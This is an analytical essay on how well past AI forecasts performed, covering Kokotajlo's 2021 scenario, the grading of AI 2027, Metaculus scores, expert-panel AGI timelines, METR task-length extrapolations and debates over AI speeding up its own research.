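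In 2012, the researchers could count only 15 of the 95 predictions as failures, because the dates of the rest had not yet passed. No prediction could have succeeded by then, since human-level AI did not exist. The 15 failures show that early optimists were wrong, but they provide little evidence about whether someone who predicted 2045 was also wrong.

Public predictions may also have been more optimistic than most researchers were. A 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, but the collection counts it as a single prediction.

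Predictors meant different things by "human-level AI", so two predictions with the same date can be quite different forecasts. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* notes that some had in mind a near-perfect copy of a person, while others meant software that could do a job more cheaply than a person without resembling one.

### A five-year scenario from 2021

On 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years (Kokotajlo, 2021). He imagined 2022, then what would follow in 2023, and so on. He gave no probabilities and expected reality to "diverge quickly" from the story.

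He was right to expect some errors, because a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 35 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 0.04%. It is fairer to judge the story by how many of its claims came true and how surprising those claims were.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checked 35 claims about 2022 to 2024:

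| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Predictions about later years were less accurate. The grader spent only about an hour judging them, mostly by intuition, and changed several verdicts after talking to Eli Lifland. Lifland later worked with Kokotajlo on another scenario, so the check was not fully independent.

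In 2026 Kokotajlo went through the whole story in an interview with the magazine editor Clara Collier. The table sorts its main claims using Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the 2025 grading and public events:

| Claim | Year in the story | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies turn language models into chatbots that people pay for | 2022 | Right | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and soon sold subscriptions |
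| Revenue can cover training costs within about a year | 2023 | Right | OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of over $2 billion a year |
| Developers focus on letting models work for longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Right | Companies built models that reason at length and use tools |
| AI assistants do useful paid work | 2026 | Right | Businesses use them widely, especially for programming |
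| Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | 2024 | Wrong | Investment and use kept growing |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong | Most of the factories were late, and the shortage got worse |
| AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy, and training on games leads to useful agents | 2025 | Wrong | Meta's Cicero played well in 2022, and agents came from training on code, mathematics and web research |
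| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate political territories | 2026 | Wrong | People of different politics still mostly use the same services |
| Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | 2024 | Unclear | The 2025 grading calls this right, but Collier says some bigger models appeared |
| Self-driving cars do not seem likely soon | 2023 | Unclear | Waymo already carried passengers without a driver, but only in a few places |
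| AI has not sped up world economic growth | 2026 | Unclear | Kokotajlo thinks he slightly underestimated the effect |

Kokotajlo's most impressive claim was that in 2025 developers would run models for longer in "bureaucracies", his word for several copies or components that pass work to each other. Programmers now build agents in much this way. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be once a model could predict text well, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

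He was more wrong about society than about the technology. He expected companies and political movements to use AI to control what people read. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he says subtle manipulation would be hard to detect. The 2025 grading also found that his technical claims were more accurate than his social ones, and that he had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

Nobody can calculate a skill score for the story, because it contains no probabilities and no comparable set of stories from 2021 exists. Kokotajlo invited critics to find a better one written at the time. That is a reasonable challenge to people who mock his errors, but we can't infer from the lack of a rival how much of his success an ordinary AI researcher could have matched.

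### How AI 2027 did in its first year

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The same group compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They calculated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

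Overall, they put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At a pace of 65%, something that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years and one month. The detailed results vary a lot:

| Quantity | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
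| Leading company's value | $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion by October |
| Task length in coding, at 80% success | Rapid growth | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |

Progress in the length of tasks AI can complete can be compared with two forecast curves, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was slower than the published curve showed but slightly faster than on a curve the forecasters' model actually produced. To their credit, the forecasters report both comparisons.

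The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew almost as expected. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75%, while averaging by category gives a lower figure. The forecasters prefer the category average because the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power.

The scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. As it predicted, companies advertised agents that could order food or book travel, but few people used them, while coding agents became popular. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was estimated at two months at most when the scenario was graded.

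These results cover less than nine months, and the forecasters graded themselves. In a later reply published by the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that company value had roughly caught up with it. The scenario's boldest claims, about AI taking over its own development, were still unresolved when the group graded it.

### Metaculus on AI

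Metaculus has a larger record, with many forecasters and precise questions. In a 2023 analysis, Metaculus staff scored 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. The *Metaculus Prediction* in this table gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%:

| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numbers and dates (continuous ranked probability score) |
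|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus published the analysis partly to answer a critic's claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". The critic had used a score of 0.237, which came from a smaller set of questions. In a simulation Metaculus ran, a perfectly calibrated community would still have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were hard to predict.

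That defence shows that the score is compatible with good calibration, but not that forecasters could tell likely events from unlikely ones. The baseline of 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every time, is also easy to beat. If the AI questions resolved "yes" as often as Metaculus questions in general (about 29%), forecasting 29% every time would have scored 0.206, almost exactly the same as the community. The Metaculus Prediction's error would still have been about 12% lower than that.

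The results for numbers and dates look stronger, with an error 44% below the baseline, but that baseline can be easy to beat. It spreads its probability evenly over the range the question writer allowed. If a question allows any date from 2022 to 2100 and most people know the event is near, a forecaster needs little insight to beat it. The scores also average over the whole time each question was open, so they include forecasts made shortly before the answer was known.

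### Which way the errors go

People forecasting AI progress have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The 2016 experts' forecast for the Putnam contest was decades too late, and both groups in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave low probabilities to mathematics results that AI soon achieved. Forecasts of AI's practical use have often been too optimistic. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

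One reason for the difference is that practical use can require far greater reliability. A translation program can be useful even if it makes one mistake in a hundred sentences, but a car that makes a dangerous mistake at one junction in a hundred is too unsafe to use. Cars also need permits, insurance and maintenance, which tests don't measure. Kokotajlo made a similar error about chip factories when he expected companies to build them faster than they could.

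He disagrees with the general version of this argument. When Collier suggested that AI optimists underestimate how long things take in the physical world, he called the idea a myth and said he had underestimated how widely people would use AI. Chatbots are evidence for his view, because anyone with a phone can start using one in a minute, but they are weaker evidence about how fast robots will spread.

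Recent forecast errors do not follow a simple rule either. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the total revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. They were too optimistic about a test and too pessimistic about practical use, which is the reverse of the usual pattern, so correcting their forecasts in the usual direction would have made both errors worse.

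A single assumption can also make a forecast badly wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, projected spending, the price of computing power and improvements in algorithms to estimate when AI could transform the economy. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the AI 2027 grading quoted a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who judged her close on spending and the price of computing power. But she had assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, and Alexander put the real figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient, and the second makes them 243 times as efficient. According to Alexander, her figure came mainly from one paper on a single image-recognition task.

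### Who gets remembered

People noticed Kokotajlo's story largely because it turned out well. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but then listed several things he got wrong. Few people look up scenarios from 2021 that failed. If 200 people each wrote a scenario with a 2% chance of being strikingly accurate by luck, about four would be expected to succeed, and the chance of at least one success would be 98%.

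Few people publish predictions so that they can hold themselves to them, but one less famous forecaster did. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), he reviewed his timeline of the near future and admitted that he had "failed a lot", though he was pleased with how much he had got right.

Selection also affects arguments about whole groups of forecasters. Collier said bold futurists had a better record on AI than sensible moderates. Kokotajlo agreed and named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected AGI in the late 2020s when that was an unusual view. But he admitted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and others had expected AGI by now. The 15 failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted also came from optimists.

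A fairer test is to choose a forecaster because of an earlier success and then score only their later predictions. *AI 2027* is such a test for Kokotajlo, because many people were watching before its outcomes were known. His 2021 story somewhat underestimated what AI could do, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. His record is still better than most, but because these errors were in opposite directions, there is no simple correction to apply to his next forecast.

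## Current forecasts of AI progress and how far ahead they can be trusted

The main unresolved forecasts of advanced AI have median dates from 2027 to 2050. They refer to different achievements, and some apply only under certain conditions, so the dates alone don't show how much the forecasters disagree.

### Who expects what, and when

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel has 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

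The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, of when AGI will exist. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as existing once more than half the panel agrees that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

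People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. An expert who gave the median answer to every question would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%. The chance would be 20% by 2039, pass 50% in about 2057, and reach 60% by 2065.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that the milestone is reached by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The group's model gave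 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.

These forecasts assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government slowing it down. The group adopted this assumption only in August. Before then, only some members had assumed it, so the group's older dates are not strictly comparable with the new ones.

Metaculus has two long-running questions. A user called Anthony posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which requires a single system to pass several tests of language, reasoning and game-playing. The other question, on general AI, adds robotics and a much harder Turing test, in which a person actively tries to expose the machine. The table combines copies of Anthony's question page from 2025 with the figures on Metaculus in late October 2026:

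| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | May 2027 | not recorded |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The predicted date for weakly general AI hardly moved, so the predicted wait fell from 22 months to about ten. The median date for general AI moved more than two and a half years earlier, and the date by which forecasters gave it a 75% chance of arriving moved from 2045 to 2036. The median for general AI had shifted much more before, from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year before The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* appeared.

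In the October 2026 figures, forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some had probably not updated their forecasts, and others may have expected Metaculus to rule that an existing system qualifies.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Forecast dates depend heavily on how the milestone is defined, even among the same people. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but doesn't expect AGI until 2050. For superforecasters, the dates are 2028 and 2047. On Metaculus, the harder definition adds about three years.

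Comparing people's answers to the same question isolates real disagreement. Experts and superforecasters differ by only three years on when AGI will arrive, but forecasts vary a lot within each group. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts is disagreement between experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

Different definitions explain much of the gap between forecasts of an Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050, since writing software is one occupation among hundreds. They explain less of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and the panel. The panel's definition is stricter about cost and covers every office job, but Metaculus's requires robotics, which should make its date later. Separating the effect of the definitions from differences between the forecasters would require asking both groups both questions.

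### Extending the trend in task length

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, publishes the measurements that many of these forecasters extrapolate. It describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each AI system that relates its chance of success to that time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

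In May 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. If task length doubles every d days, then after t days it will be

3.1 hours × 2^(t/d)

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, d. A doubling time of 207 days is close to the average over METR's record since 2019, but estimates for recent progress are shorter. The AI Futures Project has estimated 4 and 4.5 months, and in January 2026 METR estimated 89 days using only models released since 2024.

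| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Task length in May 2027 | Growth in three years | Task length in May 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 11 hours | 39 times | 120 hours (three weeks of full-time work) |
| 4 months | 8 times | 25 hours | 510 times | 1,600 hours (nine or ten months) |
| 89 days | 17 times | 53 hours | 5,100 times | 16,000 hours (about eight years) |

The fastest projection is five times the slowest after one year, 130 times after three years, and 11 million times after ten. This gap is the slope error from the formula for trend forecasts, which grows in proportion to the horizon on a logarithmic scale and so grows exponentially when measured in hours. By 2036, even the slowest rate gives tasks that would take one person more than 300 years, so by then either the trend will have changed or the measure will have become meaningless.

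People whose forecasts of task length in 2029 differ by a factor of 130 can be less than two years apart on when AI will reach a given task length. For example, task length must double 5.75 times to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours). That happens in October 2027 at the fastest rate, April 2028 at the middle rate and August 2029 at the slowest.

Errors in the starting value matter less than errors in the slope. If the true figure for May 2026 was half of METR's, every date comes one doubling time later, or seven months at most. But the slope has become hard to measure. METR put the task length at which the same model succeeds 50% of the time at 16 hours or more, and warns that its current tasks don't reliably measure anything above that. It also skips some models because the tests take a lot of work to run. The data are therefore least reliable for the newest systems, where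 researchers most need them to choose between the three rates.

Also, no one knows what task length an AI would have to handle to count as an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite length would be enough, so they now prefer other methods.

### Early results for the panel

Some of the panel's short-range forecasts have already proved too low. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict AI's best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the experts had forecast.

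A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A system that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one system does this rises when several companies try. The experts underestimated the best score, but the result is weak evidence of how much they underestimated AI's ability.

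In the 2026 survey, the panel forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. With more than seven months left, AI had passed the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. At the slowest growth rate in the table, the task length would reach about 7 hours by the end of December. However, Mythos may have been ahead of the trend, in which case growth would be slower over the next few months.

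The experts' answers also imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but going from there to 8 hours in 2030 means doubling every two and a half to three years or so. The experts may expect a sharp slowdown, or they may not have compared their answers. Each figure is a median, so perhaps no single expert holds both views. At 207 days per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the eight-hour forecast will be an early test of whether the panel is too cautious.

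In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with various groups' forecasts and also found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but his ranking of superforecasters and experts matches the Forecasting Research Institute's results from its 2022 tournament. In the newer panel's surveys up to December 2025, experts tended to expect more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed, but in spring 2026 superforecasters gave the earlier median dates for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

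If the panel has underestimated progress on tests, that is fairly weak evidence that its date for AGI is too late, because AGI as the panel defines it also depends on cost and on work unlike any coding test.

### Does AI that speeds up AI research make past records irrelevant?

Lifland and colleagues think AI has begun to speed up its own development noticeably. If so, each improvement will bring the next one sooner, and forecasts based on past rates will underestimate progress. Their preferred measure is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Anthropic employees put it at 1.25 for a model released in September 2025 and at 4 in an April 2026 survey.

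Those two numbers are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a different kind of average. Employees may also overestimate how much their product helps them. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

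Kokotajlo settles on a present uplift of 2. He assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Other starting values give these dates:

| Present uplift | Source of the estimate | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic employees | September 2027 |
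| 2 | Kokotajlo | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | METR, upper figure | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | METR, lower figure | Spring 2030 |

Even the lowest estimate delays the milestone by only two years, so the dispute is mainly about whether the growth will continue. The value would have to double almost nine times from 1.04 without the growth slowing. If each doubling took ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's own starting value would put the milestone in early 2030.

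The group also extrapolated revenue and task length, and was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. A reader also objected that a speedup is no evidence that AI can work without programmers. A tool can make someone twenty times as fast and still produce nothing on its own.

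Sceptics reply that people have often predicted a break with the past and been wrong, as with early forecasts of human-level AI, and that research needs more than programming. If half of a project's time goes to coding and half to waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, AI that makes the coding twenty times as fast makes the project only 1.9 times as fast. More computing power would shorten the wait, but it requires buildings and electricity. The panel's median expert expects the largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, 2.6 times the 2024 level. That is rapid growth for an industry that uses so much energy, but slow compared with a quantity that doubles every few months.

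Overall progress has not clearly accelerated in 2026 either. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, is growing by 15 points a year, about its average rate since 2024. They have also accepted some of the sceptics' points in revising their model. It now includes the time needed to train new systems after each discovery, which makes the fastest scenarios less likely. Lifland thinks a shortage of training data could cause delays, and Halstead suggests that unreliability or misalignment could limit AI's usefulness even as its technical skill grows.

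Small changes in the speed of doubling show why neither side can win this argument quickly. Suppose task length now takes four months to double. In one case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, in another all take the same time, and in a third each takes 10% more:

| Each doubling takes | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 6.7 times | 110 times |
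| The same time | 8 times | 510 times |
| 10% less time than the last | 10 times | 3.8 million times |

After a year, the noise in the measurements could easily hide the difference between these cases. After three years, they describe different worlds.

The failed predictions that sceptics cite are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of an early date. They are weaker evidence for a late date, because when they were made no AI system did a measurable share of the programming. The evidence for acceleration is newer and more specific, but estimates of its current size range from 4% to 300%. A forecaster who takes both kinds of evidence seriously should widen the range of possible dates in both directions.

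### Trends, milestones and social effects

How much trust an AI forecast deserves depends on what it predicts as well as how far ahead it looks. Measured trends one or two years ahead have the best support. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, who forecast the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
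|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Every forecast was much closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change would have been, although that baseline is easy to beat when everyone knows that scores are rising. An OpenAI model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, so a score of 40% was easier to foresee. Even so, these are respectable forecasts of large changes, and they fit the evidence from technology costs that trends continue reasonably well over short periods.

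We cannot tell whose long-range forecasts to believe from how well they predict test scores. In the same survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the scores about equally well. Some people who expect it later predict the same scores but think they are a weaker guide to how well AI can do real work. According to Epoch AI, this is an important part of the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades.

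Forecasts of when AI will reach a defined milestone have weaker support. The researchers surveyed in 2016 got the number of achievements over ten years roughly right but predicted poorly which ones they would be. Forecast dates can also shift by years without any new developments in AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later than its April 2025 estimate, mostly because the group had improved its model. If a change of method can shift the median that far in eight months, the uncertainty is at least several years, and a median of 2028 is better read as the middle of a range that extends well into the 2030s.

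Milestones can be hard to observe. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company would rather fire its programmers than give up AI, unless it has to choose. The panel's question avoids this problem because the panel's members vote on the answer, but forecasters must then predict how cautious the voters will be as well as what AI will be able to do.

Forecasts of AI's social effects decades ahead have the least support. Forecasters must be right about the technology, how quickly people adopt it, and how governments and workers respond. The panel's experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who considered that level the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. No measurement could show which level is correct, so the forecast fails the clairvoyance test.

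Later surveys ask about more concrete outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considers a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI progresses rapidly. Researchers could check both forecasts, but they can score the one about life expectancy only if rapid progress happens, and even then people will disagree about how much of the gain came from AI.

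The panel also forecast the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies with a year of experience or less. That share was 15% in 2023 and about 7% at the time of the survey, and the median expert expects it to stay close to 7% through 2040.
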